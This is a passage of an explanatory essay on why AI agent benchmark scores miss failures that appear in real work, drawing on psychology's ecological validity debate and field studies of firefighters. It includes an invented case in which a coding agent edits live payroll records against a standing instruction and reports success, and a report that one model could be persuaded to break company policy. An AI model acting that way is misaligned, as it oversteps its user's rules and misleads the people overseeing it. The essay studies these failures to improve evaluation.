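# Why benchmark scores miss failures that appear only when AI agents do real work

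## What a benchmark run contains and what a workflow adds

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools in repeated steps to pursue a goal. It runs a command, reads the result, picks the next command, and continues until it finishes or something stops it. Along the way it may edit files or send messages. To do this, the model needs software around it, called a harness (also called a "scaffold"), which gives it tools, memory, permissions and stopping rules. Claude Code, the coding product of the AI company Anthropic, is a harness. Anyone who tests an agent therefore tests a model and a harness together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out.

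Much of people's trust in agents rests on benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with an environment and a scoring rule, used to compare agents. A grader, which may be a test suite, some other program, a model or a person, decides whether each attempt passed. The format dates to the late 1980s, when DARPA, the US defence research agency, began to set concrete shared problems with unseen test data to find out whether the research it funded was making progress. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) recounts this history and lists the problem, the data, the metric and a public leaderboard as the four parts of a benchmark, so ranking is part of the format.

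### One run from start to finish

The best-documented example comes from coding. On GitHub, a site where programmers share code, a user files an "issue" (a bug report or feature request) and a developer answers with a "pull request" (a proposed change). For *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They selected accepted pull requests that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests and kept only the cases where the human fix made at least one failing test pass, which left 2,294 tasks. OpenAI later had software engineers check 1,699 of these for vague wording and unfair tests, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

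One of the 500 tasks involves Django, a framework for building websites. The issue, titled "UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames", is that a person could register a name with an invisible line break at the end. The fix changes the end of the pattern that usernames must match.

Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes how the research group runs such a task. The agent starts in a Linux container with a copy of the project and no network connection. Epoch deletes every entry in the project's change history that postdates the issue, because those entries include the human fix. The prompt contains the issue text, a list of tools, a budget of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and an instruction not to modify the tests. The agent then takes one action at a time and sees the output. After each turn, the harness reports the remaining budget, and if the agent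 exceeds it, the harness makes it submit whatever it has.

Next comes the grader. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes two sets of tests, both hidden from the agent. Some fail on the old code and have to pass now. For the Django task, that would mean something like submitting a username with a line break and expecting a refusal. The others passed before and have to go on passing, so that the fix breaks nothing else. If every test passes, the attempt scores 1. If any fails, it scores 0. The next task begins in a clean environment, and the benchmark score is the average:

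score = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N) / N

where each s is 1 or 0 and N, in Epoch's version, is 484, because 16 tasks would not run reliably on its machines.

The best model in 2023 scored 1.96% on the original SWE-bench. By February 2026, the top score on the Verified set was 80.9%, and OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it. Its engineers had audited 138 problems that one of its models often failed and found material faults in the tests or wording of 59.4% of them. They also found that leading models had seen some of the solutions in training. Epoch now labels the benchmark "Flawed". These defects are specific to one benchmark, and better tasks would fix them. *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026), a survey, lists successors with cleaner data, other programming languages, images and longer jobs. The basic format has changed less. *SWE-Together* (2026) describes most coding benchmarks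 as static, meaning that the agent gets a complete task description at the start and the grader checks only the final code.

A run also produces a session log, a stored record of the user's messages, the agent's replies and its tool calls during one stretch of use. Published results usually omit this log. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) object to reporting only whether the agent passed or failed.

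### The same job in a company

In this invented example, a company sells payroll software whose sign-up form has the same bug as Django's. One of its developers starts working with a coding agent at nine on a Wednesday morning. Early in the session, she tells it that nobody should touch employee records until Friday's pay run is finished. An hour later, she pastes in the bug report and asks for a fix. The agent finds the faulty pattern, corrects it and adds a test.

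While the agent works, the support desk tells her that eleven people already have usernames with a line break in them. She types, "clean up the existing ones too." The agent has her credentials, which give it access to both the live database and the practice copy. The harness asks her to approve each command, but she is in a meeting and approves four in a row. The agent strips the line breaks from eleven live records, gets no error message, and reports that the job is done.

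The next morning a colleague reviews the code change, which is two lines and a test. It is correct, and he merges it. The patch does not include the database edit. On Friday the payroll program, which matches people by exact username, fails to find eleven of them, and they do not get paid. The colleague gets the complaints because he maintains the sign-up code.

SWE-bench's grader would pass this patch. People could disagree about how far the agent was at fault, because the developer's later message could be read as lifting her earlier rule. An experienced colleague would probably have asked her whether the rule still applied.

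A workflow is the sequence of real work an agent joins, including its users, live systems, standing rules and the people who use its output. The payroll workflow contains several things that the Django run lacks, and most of them have turned up in records of real use:

- **A request that changes.** The text of a SWE-bench issue is complete and final. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, who studied 20,574 real coding sessions, write that developers rarely give a full specification at the start and often change direction once they see what the agent produces.
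- **A rule from outside the task.** In the same sessions the commonest complaint was that the agent had broken an explicit constraint, which happened in 38% of the 16,118 breakdowns that Tang and colleagues identified.
- **Local knowledge.** Microsoft's *What AI benchmarks are not telling you* (2026) names private code, team conventions and instruction files as things no SWE-bench agent meets. The article adds the cycle of running code, reading errors and correcting them, but that item is wrong for Epoch's version, where the agent can do all three.
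- **Live systems.** A mistake in Epoch's container disappears with the container. The payroll records stay changed.
- **A supervisor with other things to do.** Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-chat*, found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in about 3% of turns, while its users interrupted it or pushed back on half of their prompts. Those users were open-source developers who had volunteered their logs, so office habits may differ. And a log of approvals would not show that the person approving was in a meeting.
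- **People who inherit the result.** METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports a study in which four current maintainers, from three of the benchmark's projects, reviewed patches that the automated grader had passed. Kirgis and colleagues put the share of passing solutions that maintainers would not merge at half.

Benchmark designers have begun to close these gaps one at a time. FrontierCode, a benchmark from the coding company Cognition, includes criteria that a code reviewer would apply. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, its graders combine hidden tests with a checklist that a project maintainer wrote, which includes whether the patch follows the project's conventions.

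In *SWE-INTERACT*, Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026) ran 75 tasks from three coding benchmarks in two forms. In one, the agent got the whole specification at the start. In the other, a second language model played the user, a terse senior developer who opened with a vague request, inspected the agent's files and gave the requirements one by one. Both forms used the same final tests. With the simulated user, the score of Anthropic's Opus 4.8 fell from 50.7% to 26.7%, and that of OpenAI's GPT 5.5 fell from 48.0% to 24.7%.

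The simulator caused part of that drop. About 12% of the failure labels marked cases where the simulated user never passed on a requirement that the tests checked. Even so, one missing piece of the workflow seems to have roughly halved the best agents' scores. The simulated user also looked at the work after every message, unlike the developer in the meeting.

### Ranking, rates and kinds of failure

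People use benchmark scores to answer three different questions, often without separating them: which agent is better, how often an agent fails, and how it fails.

A benchmark score is meant to show which agent is better. Every agent gets the same tasks, the same clean start and the same grader, so a broken task tends to lower all the scores together and may not change the ranking. The ranking can also stay roughly the same when conditions change. In SWE-INTERACT, Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5 led both with and without the simulated user. The lower ranks were less stable. Sonnet 4.6 came last of five models when it worked alone and third when it had a user, but it was only three tasks behind the next model in the solo runs, so the difference may be noise.

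It is harder to determine how often an agent fails. A failure rate needs a denominator, the number of opportunities for failure, which in a benchmark is its N tasks. The rate also depends on what counts as success. Anthropic's guide gives the example of an agent that succeeds on 75% of attempts. Its chance of succeeding three times in a row is 0.75³, or about 42%, and that may be the figure that matters to a customer who uses the agent every day.

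The larger problem is what the tasks represent. Freiesleben and Zezulka give sufficient conditions for a benchmark average to estimate performance on new cases: the test data are independent of the models, the cases are independent draws from one distribution, and there are enough of them. For SWE-bench, that distribution is at best accepted and tested fixes to a dozen popular Python projects, which doesn't include the payroll company's work on Wednesday. Psychologists have argued for decades about when results carry over from one setting to another, a question they call ecological validity.

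Absolute benchmark scores can be unreliable even for the tasks the benchmark covers. Kirgis and colleagues found errors or ambiguities in 25 of the 50 tasks in τ-Bench Airline, in which an agent serves simulated airline customers. When they dropped those tasks, the average share of tasks that agents solved in all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

A failure mode is a recurring way of going wrong, as distinct from one failed attempt. The payroll story is a single failure, in a run that would have scored 1. If agents regularly let a new instruction displace an older rule without asking, that is a failure mode. An average of ones and zeros doesn't record how agents fail. Kirgis and colleagues give the example of two coding agents that both score 0, although one fails through a small syntax error and the other by deleting an entire branch of the project's code.

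Agents with similar scores can also behave quite differently. In the τ-Bench runs, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo scored about the same on the five-out-of-five measure, but customers could talk GPT-4 Turbo into breaking company policy roughly four times as often. Kirgis and colleagues learned this from the session logs, after they thought to look for persuasion. A grader can only count the types of failure that someone has already thought to check for.

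That result came from benchmark logs, with no real customers involved, so fieldwork is not the only way to find such failures. Some of the failures that a score leaves out are still recorded in the test logs, and closer reading would reveal them. Others can happen only when the work involves a pay run, a meeting or a colleague. So the question is which failures a scored test loses, at which step, and which of them researchers can find or measure only by observing real work.

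Three field methods might provide those observations. In a diary study, participants repeatedly record events or answer short questions during normal life or work, so the developer might have noted that evening that she approved four commands without reading them. Telemetry is usage data that software records automatically across many users, and it could show how often people approve commands within a second or two of being asked. An incident database is a curated collection of reported failures or near misses, and it would include the eleven missing salaries if someone at the company chose to report them.

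## The dispute over ecological validity

People who distrust a benchmark often complain that it lacks ecological validity, meaning that it doesn't resemble real work. The psychologist who coined the term meant something narrower and had a different name for this kind of resemblance. The two ideas call for different checks, and a benchmark can pass one and fail the other.

### Brunswik's lens model

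Egon Brunswik worked on perception in Vienna and later at the University of California. He held that people and animals rarely have direct access to what they need to know. A farmer cannot see tomorrow's weather, so he infers it from cues such as today's temperature and rainfall, any of which can mislead him. In Brunswik's "lens model", the cues are the lens through which a person views the object (Brunswik Society, 2025).

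*The Reality of “Real-Life” Neuroscience* (Holleman, Hooge and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the model with an observer guessing a stranger's age from hair colour, skin, posture and clothing. The model uses three correlations, which are numbers from −1 to +1 that measure how closely two quantities go together. The ecological validity of a cue, such as grey hair, is its correlation with the stranger's actual age. "Cue utilisation" is the correlation between the cue and the guess, and it measures how far the observer relies on that cue. The observer's "achievement" is the correlation between the guess and the actual age.

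In this sense, ecological validity is a property of a cue, not of an experiment. A cue can have low ecological validity without anyone having made a mistake, as with clothing, which is just a weak sign of age.

Brunswik had a separate objection to experiments. Researchers of his day studied learning by putting rats in mazes where the food was always on the right, or always behind the black door. The experimenter had made position or door colour a perfect predictor of food. Outside the laboratory, most such correlations fall between zero and one, so these experiments showed how rats learn from perfect cues, which they seldom encounter.

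Coding benchmarks tie two variables together in the same way. SWE-bench counts a bug as fixed if the hidden tests pass, so the correlation between passing the tests and success is 1 by construction. In a company, passing tests are good evidence that a bug is fixed, but they don't guarantee it.

Brunswik's remedy was representative design, which means sampling situations, as well as participants, from the populations to which the researcher wants to generalise. In *Perception and the Representative Design of Psychological Experiments* (1956), he accused his colleagues of taking care to sample enough people while hardly thinking about sampling what those people responded to. His main examples were studies of whether people can judge intelligence from a face. One used 63 judges and another used 274, but each used only 12 faces. A newspaper had even reported a crowd's failure to tell a railroad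 president from a criminal on a stage as proof that nobody can judge character by appearance, although the crowd had judged only two people.

A study that uses only a few faces may get a different result with another set. An earlier researcher pooled his judges' ratings of 20 photographs and found a correlation of 0.51 between rated and actual intelligence. Brunswik pooled ratings of 46 photographs and found correlations between 0 and 0.1. He suspected that situations vary more than people do, which would make it more important to sample situations than people.

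SWE-bench has many tasks, but they come from only 12 projects, so for a claim about software projects in general, the sample size is closer to 12. For a claim about how people hand work to an agent, the sample size is arguably one, because every task is given as a finished written issue.

Kenneth Hammond, who had been Brunswik's student and spent much of his career defending him, reviewed experimenters' objections in *Representative Design* (1998). Some said that nobody can sample situations. Hammond replied that recordings were making it easy, since a researcher could replay real radar tapes to weather forecasters. (Deployment simulation, which replays the opening of real past conversations to a new AI model, is a version of the same idea.) Others said they did not want to generalise and only wanted to know what happened under the conditions that tested their hypothesis. Hammond thought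 the two sides were at an impasse on this point, and asked authors at least to make their position clear.

### How the term changed its meaning

According to Hammond, someone in the early 1970s began using "ecological validity" to mean that a laboratory result would hold outside the laboratory, and the usage spread. The term, which had described a property of cues, now described a property of studies. It displaced representative design without requiring the sampling that representative design involved. Hammond found it ironic that psychologists who had dismissed Brunswik's method were now demanding something like it under the wrong name, and that an author could claim to have met the demand because the experiment somehow resembled "real life".

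Kihlstrom (2021), in *Ecological Validity and "Ecological Validity"*, defends the change, which he credits to the psychologist Martin Orne. He argues that both uses are legitimate because the validity of an experiment's cues determines the validity of the experiment. The rat maze fits this argument, since it misrepresents a rat's life by making door colour too reliable a cue. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Ecological Validity* likewise treats the term's evolution as harmless. That seems right about the word, but Hammond's better point is that the new use came with no procedure, so anyone could apply it to anything. The encyclopedia entry itself describes researchers who use the term as a "checkbox" for their own studies or a "cudgel" against other people's.

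In 1977, the developmental psychologist Urie Bronfenbrenner defined ecological validity as the extent to which the environment that participants experience has the properties the investigator supposes it to have (quoted in Holleman, Hooge and colleagues, 2020, *The ‘Real-World Approach’ and Its Problems*). Researchers can check this, and it doesn't require the study to look like everyday life. A laboratory is a good place to study how young children react to a strange room, but a bad place to study how they behave at home, because the strangeness makes them anxious.

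Some benchmark faults are failures of ecological validity in Bronfenbrenner's sense. When SWE-INTERACT's simulated user failed to pass on a requirement, the designers assumed the agent had a chance to learn about it, but it didn't. Researchers can find such faults by reading logs and task files, without observing anyone at work.

### Neisser's charge and the laboratory's reply

The best-known dispute over the newer meaning took place among memory researchers. In 1976 Ulric Neisser warned that if an experiment differs from the everyday world in crucial ways, its results may have no bearing on what researchers actually want to understand. The warning, which Holleman and colleagues quote, applies only when the differences are crucial.

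Two years later Neisser opened a conference on practical aspects of memory with a much harsher talk. Kvavilashvili and Ellis (2004) list his charges in *Ecological validity and the real-life/laboratory controversy in memory research*. He said that a century of experiments had produced few discoveries, and that many of the established laws were obvious to kindergarten children. He also said that psychologists had neglected questions ordinary people care about, such as why they forget appointments, and had used materials that rarely occur in everyday life, such as lists of unrelated words.

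The best-known reply was Banaji and Crowder's *The Bankruptcy of Everyday Memory* (1989). They distinguished whether a study's methods are lifelike from whether its results generalise, two questions that Neisser's followers tended to conflate. Everyone would like a study to have both qualities, and a study with neither is worthless, so the dispute is about studies that have only one. Of these, Banaji and Crowder firmly preferred studies with contrived methods and general results.

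Their examples of lifelike studies that failed are fairly damning. One researcher interviewed people who had been in or seen real traffic accidents, and reported that those with stronger stereotypes about drivers recalled fewer physical details. But she measured the stereotypes after the accident, which might have shaped them, and she had no control over what each person had seen. She could compare a driver's memory with a witness's in only 13 of 500 cases. Another researcher kept records on a 47-day cycling tour of Scandinavia and later asked his wife how often various things had happened, such as posting a card. She did better than people who had not been on the tour.

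On the other side, Banaji and Crowder describe an experiment in which people sat at a screen and memorised invented names. Repetition helped most when the gaps between repetitions grew, a rule anyone can use when learning a language. Other laboratory work had found that people can hold fewer words in mind if the words take longer to say. Two researchers noticed that Welsh names for digits take longer to say than English ones. They predicted that Welsh schoolchildren would score lower on the digit-memory part of intelligence tests but not on the other parts, and field data supported the prediction.

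Banaji and Crowder argued that natural settings vary enormously, so a result from one, with its dozens of uncontrolled factors, may not carry over even to another natural setting. They concluded that the more complex a phenomenon is, the more it needs to be studied in a laboratory.

This argument is strong when applied to agents. Suppose a company's records show that one agent completed 90% of its jobs and another completed 80%. The second agent might still be the better one if staff had learned to give it the harder jobs. A benchmark avoids this problem by giving both agents the same tasks. Anyone who wants to replace benchmarks with field records has to account for how the jobs were assigned.

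Banaji and Crowder did concede that researchers need to test diligently whether laboratory principles apply elsewhere, and that some sciences, including parts of the study of animal behaviour, need natural observation just to define what they are studying. They denied that memory research was one of these sciences, but the study of agent failures may well be. Memory researchers in 1989 had a hundred years of catalogued effects to work from, whereas nobody has a settled list of the ways agents go wrong inside a company.

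*American Psychologist*, which had published the attack, printed replies in 1991. Kvavilashvili and Ellis report that Martin Conway, Stephen Ceci and Bronfenbrenner defended everyday memory research, Henry Roediger sided with the laboratory, and most contributors thought the two approaches were complementary. Endel Tulving called the debate "little more than a tempest in the teapot". Kvavilashvili and Ellis themselves argue that Banaji and Crowder chose their examples selectively and attacked a position that nobody held by then. Neisser had written in 1976 that he did not want to end laboratory experiments, and by 1988 he was praising the newer ones.

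They also report a result directly relevant to benchmarks. Field studies tended to find that people do better when they recall events freely than when they pick from a set of alternatives, while laboratory studies tended to find the opposite. Asher Koriat and Morris Goldsmith noticed that researchers were measuring different things in the two kinds of study, so the conflict did not prove that laboratory results mislead, as it had seemed to.

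An invented example shows how this can happen. A witness sees 20 details. Asked to recall them freely, she mentions 8 and gets 7 right. When she has to answer 20 multiple-choice questions about them, she gets 14 right. Laboratory researchers usually divided correct answers by the total number of details, which gives 70% for multiple choice and 35% for free recall. Field researchers divided correct answers by the number of answers given, which gives 70% for multiple choice and 88% for free recall. Koriat and Goldsmith varied both the measure and whether people could decline to answer within the laboratory, and they obtained the "field" result there, so the setting had not caused the difference.

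Gaps between benchmarks and real work need the same scrutiny, because "the benchmark doesn't match reality" can describe different problems. Maintainers rejected SWE-bench patches that the automated grader had passed. Only the judge had changed, so a better grader could narrow that gap. In SWE-INTERACT, the grader stayed the same but the conditions of the work changed.

### What the phrase "real world" leaves out

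In their longer critique, Holleman and colleagues challenge the assumptions behind the popular use of the term. The most basic is that there is a "real world" to which results either generalise or don't. They discuss a study in which pairs of people baked a cake together and seldom looked at each other. The researchers regretted that they could not generalise about how much people look at a partner in "any given real-world interaction". Holleman and colleagues reply that no such category exists, only specific situations such as baking a cake, sharing a meal, sitting in a waiting room or visiting a garage sale. People may well use their eyes differently in each.

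Another assumption is that studies can be placed on a scale from artificial to natural. Holleman and colleagues revisit a dispute from 1899 over Edward Thorndike's experiments, in which he shut hungry cats in boxes that opened when the cat pushed a latch, and timed their escapes. Wesley Mills objected that cats in small enclosures cannot act naturally. Thorndike answered that Mills had pointed to no concrete fault in the boxes: "He simply names them unnatural." A benchmark designer could give the same answer to critics who object to the Linux container, since a company might run its own agent in one. The specific feature that matters in Epoch's version of SWE-bench is that no one else depends on the files.

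Critics also assume that the laboratory is simple and the world is complex. Vision researchers often show people Gabor patches, which are blurred, striped discs that a formula describes exactly. The researcher considers a patch simpler than a photograph of zebras, but a participant may find the photograph familiar and the patch odd. Mathematicians and physicists have many measures of complexity, but psychologists who call a situation complex seldom say which one they mean. Difficulty is a similarly poor guide to realism for agents. In the payroll example, the step that left people unpaid was removing eleven line breaks, which was probably easier than finding the faulty pattern in the code.

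Holleman and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot add up a study's naturalness and complexity to get its overall ecological validity. They recommend that researchers name the context they care about, state which variables matter in it and how those vary, and show how the experiment represents them.

SWE-bench already does much of what the remedy requires, since it states exactly where its tasks came from and how they were filtered. A manager who reads the score as a forecast for payroll software is mostly to blame for the mistake. The remedy is useful because it correctly assigns responsibility for such misreadings.

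It is less help in deciding what to specify. No description of a context can include everything. Hammond's answer was that a theory should identify the variables that would change the result if ignored, but no one has such a theory for agents. A careful description of the payroll job might list the programming language, the size of the codebase and the agent's access to the database. It would probably not mention that the person approving commands was in a meeting, or that an instruction from an hour earlier still applied. People tend to add such details after seeing them cause trouble. Holleman and colleagues partly acknowledge this, since they cite proposals that researchers observe everyday behaviour before designing experiments. Their remedy therefore depends on prior observation.

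In *Keep it real*, Nastase, Goldstein and Hasson (2020) defend naturalistic research on the brain but concede that representative samples may lack the statistical power to study rare events. If an agent destroys data in one session out of 1,000, a random sample of 500 sessions has a 61% chance (0.999⁵⁰⁰) of containing no case. A researcher could study that failure better by building situations that provoke it, but this would not show how often it happens in ordinary use.

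Some conclusions don't need a representative sample. Banaji and Crowder borrow an example from Douglas Mook's defence of artificial experiments. Harry Harlow gave infant monkeys a choice between a wire "mother" and a cloth one. Monkeys meet neither in the jungle, but their preference for cloth was enough to refute the theory that they love their mothers only for food. Similarly, if an agent alters live records in a single contrived test after being told to leave them alone, that refutes the claim that it never disobeys such an instruction.

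### A benchmark score as a cue

In the popular sense, a benchmark has ecological validity if its results would hold at work. In Brunswik's more exact sense, its ecological validity is the correlation, across agents, between score and success at work. The score is the cue, success at work is the object, and the buyer choosing an agent is the observer. A test that looks nothing like a job could therefore have high ecological validity, and a lifelike test could have low validity if its grader is broken.

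Here is an invented example with five agents. The last two columns show their success rates at two companies, where they happen to rank in the same order.

| Agent | Rank by benchmark score | Rank in the field | Success at company X | Success at company Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 94% | 40% |
| B | 2 | 1 | 95% | 45% |
| C | 3 | 4 | 92% | 20% |
| D | 4 | 3 | 93% | 30% |
| E | 5 | 5 | 90% | 10% |

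Spearman's correlation compares two rankings. With d as the difference between an agent's two ranks and n as the number of agents:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 4) / (5 × 24) = 0.8

That is a strong correlation, and a buyer with no other information would do well to use the score, but it is less reliable than it looks. Five agents can finish in 120 different orders, and 8 of those would give 0.8 or more, so a worthless benchmark would do this well about one time in fifteen. The correlation also depends on which agents are compared. Brunswik criticised one of the face studies for using children from the extremes of intelligence. Similarly, someone who compared agents from 2023 with agents from 2026 could get a high correlation from almost any test, because nearly everything about them has improved.

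Even a well-established correlation of 0.8 would leave most of a buyer's questions unanswered, because it is the same at company X, where every agent is fairly dependable, and at company Y, where the best one fails more than half the time. Brunswik himself drew this distinction when he wrote that the validity of a test lets us predict someone's position relative to others, while a proper sample of situations lets us predict an absolute score.

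The correlation also doesn't show how the agents fail. Suppose that whenever agent A fails at company X, it damages records, leaves no error message and reports success, while agent B stops and asks for help whenever it gets stuck. If the two agents swapped these habits, every number in the table would stay the same, including the correlation, but a sensible buyer might choose differently. A representative sample of situations wouldn't fix this by itself if the grader still recorded only passes and failures.

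A valid complaint against a benchmark therefore has to specify which situations it concerns, how they were sampled, and which conclusion is at risk. "SWE-bench is unrealistic" specifies none of these. In the payroll case, the situations might be sessions in which a user sets a rule and later asks for something that conflicts with it. The sample might be every such session at ten companies in one month, including the ones that ended well. The conclusion at risk would be that agents with high scores seldom break their users' rules, though the ranking of the agents may still hold. Researchers have to know that such sessions happen before they can sample them, and the psychologists who studied experts in the field began with observation.

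## What field studies of experts found that laboratories had missed

Naturalistic decision making, the study of how experienced people decide in real settings, began in the mid-1980s with funding from the US Army. The Army had spent years trying to turn laboratory findings about decisions into training and software, and Klein (1997), in *Making Decisions in Natural Environments*, calls the results very disappointing. Klein is not a neutral judge, because his company did some of the research that the Army funded next.

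In July 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, a US Navy cruiser with the Aegis combat system, mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking warplane and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. Navy investigators found that Aegis had correctly recorded the airliner climbing while crew members were reporting that it was descending, so the system would have passed a test of whether it could track an aircraft. According to Kahneman and Klein's *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the disaster led the Navy to start a research programme on decisions under stress. In 1989 about 30 researchers who had studied people such as firefighters, nuclear plant controllers and military officers met to look for what their findings had in common.

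The meeting produced a book, *Decision Making in Action* (Klein, Orasanu and colleagues, 1993). In its opening chapter, Judith Orasanu and Terry Connolly complain that researchers had concentrated mostly on the "decision event", the moment when a person with clear and stable goals surveys a known set of options and picks one. One of their counterexamples is a fire in a four-storey apartment building, where the commander has no list of options to choose from and his goal changes partway through. He sees a burning laundry chute through a basement window and sends his crew inside to put the fire out from above. Then he sees smoke pouring from the eaves and realises the fire has reached the top floor. He calls for a second unit and tells his crew to stop fighting the fire and search for people, room by room.

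According to Klein, these researchers were interested in conditions such as time pressure, unclear goals, changing circumstances, high stakes and people with long experience. Experimenters usually removed these conditions on purpose because they make data hard to interpret. SWE-bench also leaves out most of them.

### Commanders who did not compare options

*A Primer on Recognition Primed Decision-Making (RPD)*, from Klein's training company, ShadowBox Training, describes his first interview with a fire chief. The chief said that he didn't make decisions and just followed protocol. When Klein asked to see the protocol, the chief admitted that it wasn't written down.

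In the study that followed, reported in *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (1988), Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco interviewed 26 officers about 32 incidents that had been unusual or hard to command. The officers had an average of 23 years of experience, and all had at least 12. The incidents were 29 fires, two rescues and a gas leak. The researchers had also tried riding along on calls, but difficult fires were too rare to justify keeping observers on standby.

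Each officer first told the whole story without interruption. The interviewers then built a timeline and looked for decision points, moments when someone could have acted differently. They found 156 in total. The officers usually couldn't name an alternative, so the interviewers asked what a novice might have been foolish enough to try, and sometimes suggested options themselves. They asked first about rules and deliberate comparison, and looked for another explanation only when the officer reported neither. They had expected commanders to narrow their choice to two options and compare them.

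The counts below separate out a fire at an oil pumping station, which the researchers treated as three incidents because it burned for almost a week.

| How the officer settled the matter | Other incidents | Pumping station | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised the situation and knew what to do | 117 | 10 | 127 |
| Compared two or more options | 10 | 8 | 18 |
| Invented a new option | 7 | 4 | 11 |
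| Chose from options that someone else supplied | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 134 | 22 | 156 |

Overall, officers relied on recognition at 81% of decision points, and 78% of their decisions took less than a minute. At the pumping station fire, they relied on recognition at only 45% of decision points, compared with 87% elsewhere. Nobody there had seen a fire like it, but the officers also had more time and often decided in groups, so inexperience may not explain the whole difference. In the original table, only 12 of the 29 decision points where officers did not rely on recognition came from this fire, although ShadowBox Training attributes most of them to it.

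Klein and his co-authors called the usual strategy recognition-primed decision making. It works like this:

1. The commander recognises the situation as typical of a kind he has met many times. He then knows which cues to watch, what should happen next, what he can achieve and what people normally do.
2. He checks events against those expectations, and if they don't match, he reconsiders what kind of situation he is in.
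3. If he has time, he imagines carrying out the normal action in this particular place.
4. If it works in his imagination, he orders it. If it almost works, he adjusts it. If it fails, he moves on to the next most typical action and imagines that.

In the simplest cases the commander recognises the situation and acts at once. The fullest version of this process comes from a rescue. A woman had jumped from a highway overpass and was hanging, barely conscious, from the supports of a road sign, while two firefighters held her arms and legs. The commander first thought of the standard harness, but it fastens from the front and she was face down. He imagined moving her into position and saw that this would endanger her and his crew. A second type of strap had the same problem, and he couldn't think of a simple enough way to use it differently. Then he remembered the belts firefighters use to clip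 themselves to ladders, which fasten from behind. He had considered four options in under a minute without comparing any of them with each other.

The belt was the wrong choice because it was made for a sturdy firefighter in a thick coat. The woman slipped through it, luckily into the arms of a second crew on a ladder below. The commander realised afterwards that he could have tied a rope to her wrists. Someone who takes the first option that seems workable will sometimes miss a better one.

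Another officer took his crew into a burning house and sprayed water on what looked like the source of the fire. The water had less effect than he expected, and the room was very hot but strangely quiet. He could not explain this, but he ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The fire had been in the basement. He credited a "sixth sense". The fireground researchers thought he had noticed that the heat, the quiet and the water's weak effect did not fit the normal pattern, which is the second step above.

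Laboratory researchers had missed this strategy largely because they gave participants a set of options, whereas nobody had given these officers options at any of the 156 decision points. Klein reports that later studies of groups such as tank platoon leaders and design engineers found that people used recognition at 50% to 95% of decision points. Researchers have also tested the model in the laboratory, and Kahneman and Klein accept that it could have originated there. Klein discovered the strategy through fieldwork, but testing it didn't require the field, and the same may be true of many agent failures.

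### How to reconstruct a decision

The fireground interviews were loosely based on the critical incident technique, which the psychologist John Flanagan developed while working for the US Army Air Forces. During the Second World War, his group asked pilots returning from combat to recall a time when they had felt acutely disoriented and to describe what they had seen, heard or felt that brought it on. Flanagan's *The critical incident technique* (1954) turned this into a general method. The researcher defines the aim of an activity, decides which incidents count, collects reports of them, sorts the reports into categories and interprets the result. Woolsey, a researcher in counselling, adds that researchers should prefer factual reports of behaviour to general impressions and include only behaviour that made a significant difference.

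At the payroll company, a researcher might ask each developer about the last time an agent clearly helped or harmed the company's records, and exactly what the agent and the developer did. The researcher could find several failure modes in a week this way, but couldn't tell how often each one happens, because nobody records the ordinary sessions needed to calculate a rate. Flanagan deliberately collected extreme cases. The University of Warwick's *Critical Incidents* (2013) quotes a passage in which he held that people identify extremes more accurately than average behaviour.

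Flanagan's technique concentrates on what people did. To find out what they noticed and thought, Klein and MacGregor (1988), in *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making*, turned the fireground interview into the critical decision method, which goes over a single event several times. Brown, Power and Gore (2024), in *Cognitive Task Analysis*, describe four passes:

1. The interviewee chooses an incident in which she made the decisions herself and tells it from start to finish. The interviewer then asks whether anything relevant happened before or after.
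2. The interviewer tells the story back, warns her that it probably contains mistakes, and asks her to correct them. Together they draw a timeline and mark the turning points.
3. They return to each turning point. The interviewer asks what she noticed, what she expected to happen, what she wanted to achieve, what else she considered and what information she lacked.
4. The interviewer asks "what if" questions, such as what a novice would have done, or what she would do differently now.

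Klein and MacGregor look for recent incidents, usually from the previous three months, and for cases where a less experienced person might have failed. They also ask about errors, because an error can show what knowledge the task required.

The method can uncover knowledge that people don't realize they have. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive, but who couldn't at first explain how. By taking the nurses through specific cases, researchers identified a range of cues. Some had not appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Nurses at a second hospital confirmed the findings.

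In the payroll case, the third pass might show that the developer assumed the four commands would run on the practice copy, and that they looked like commands she had approved dozens of times. She too may have been making recognition-primed decisions, but mistook the situation for a familiar one.

All of this depends on memory. In his chapter of *Decision Making in Action*, the human factors researcher David Woods describes using process tracing as a "field experiment" to reduce that dependence. The researcher learns what makes the work difficult, then writes a realistic problem that contains those difficulties and gives it to people who do the job, often in a simulator. She records what they see, say and do, and matches the records to what the machine was doing at each moment. She can then compare how different people reached their decisions on the same problem.

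Process tracing falls between laboratory and field research. Participants have real experience and work on a problem like one they might meet on the job, but the researcher decides what goes wrong and can repeat it. To study how developers approve an agent's changes, she could ask 20 of them to fix the username bug while answering messages from colleagues, and have the agent propose a change to live records halfway through. As with any contrived test, she would first have to know about the problem, in this case that developers approve changes while distracted.

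### Machines that worked and people who were caught out

Engineers usually test a machine against its specification. But researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines and systems, kept finding problems with automation that met its specification.

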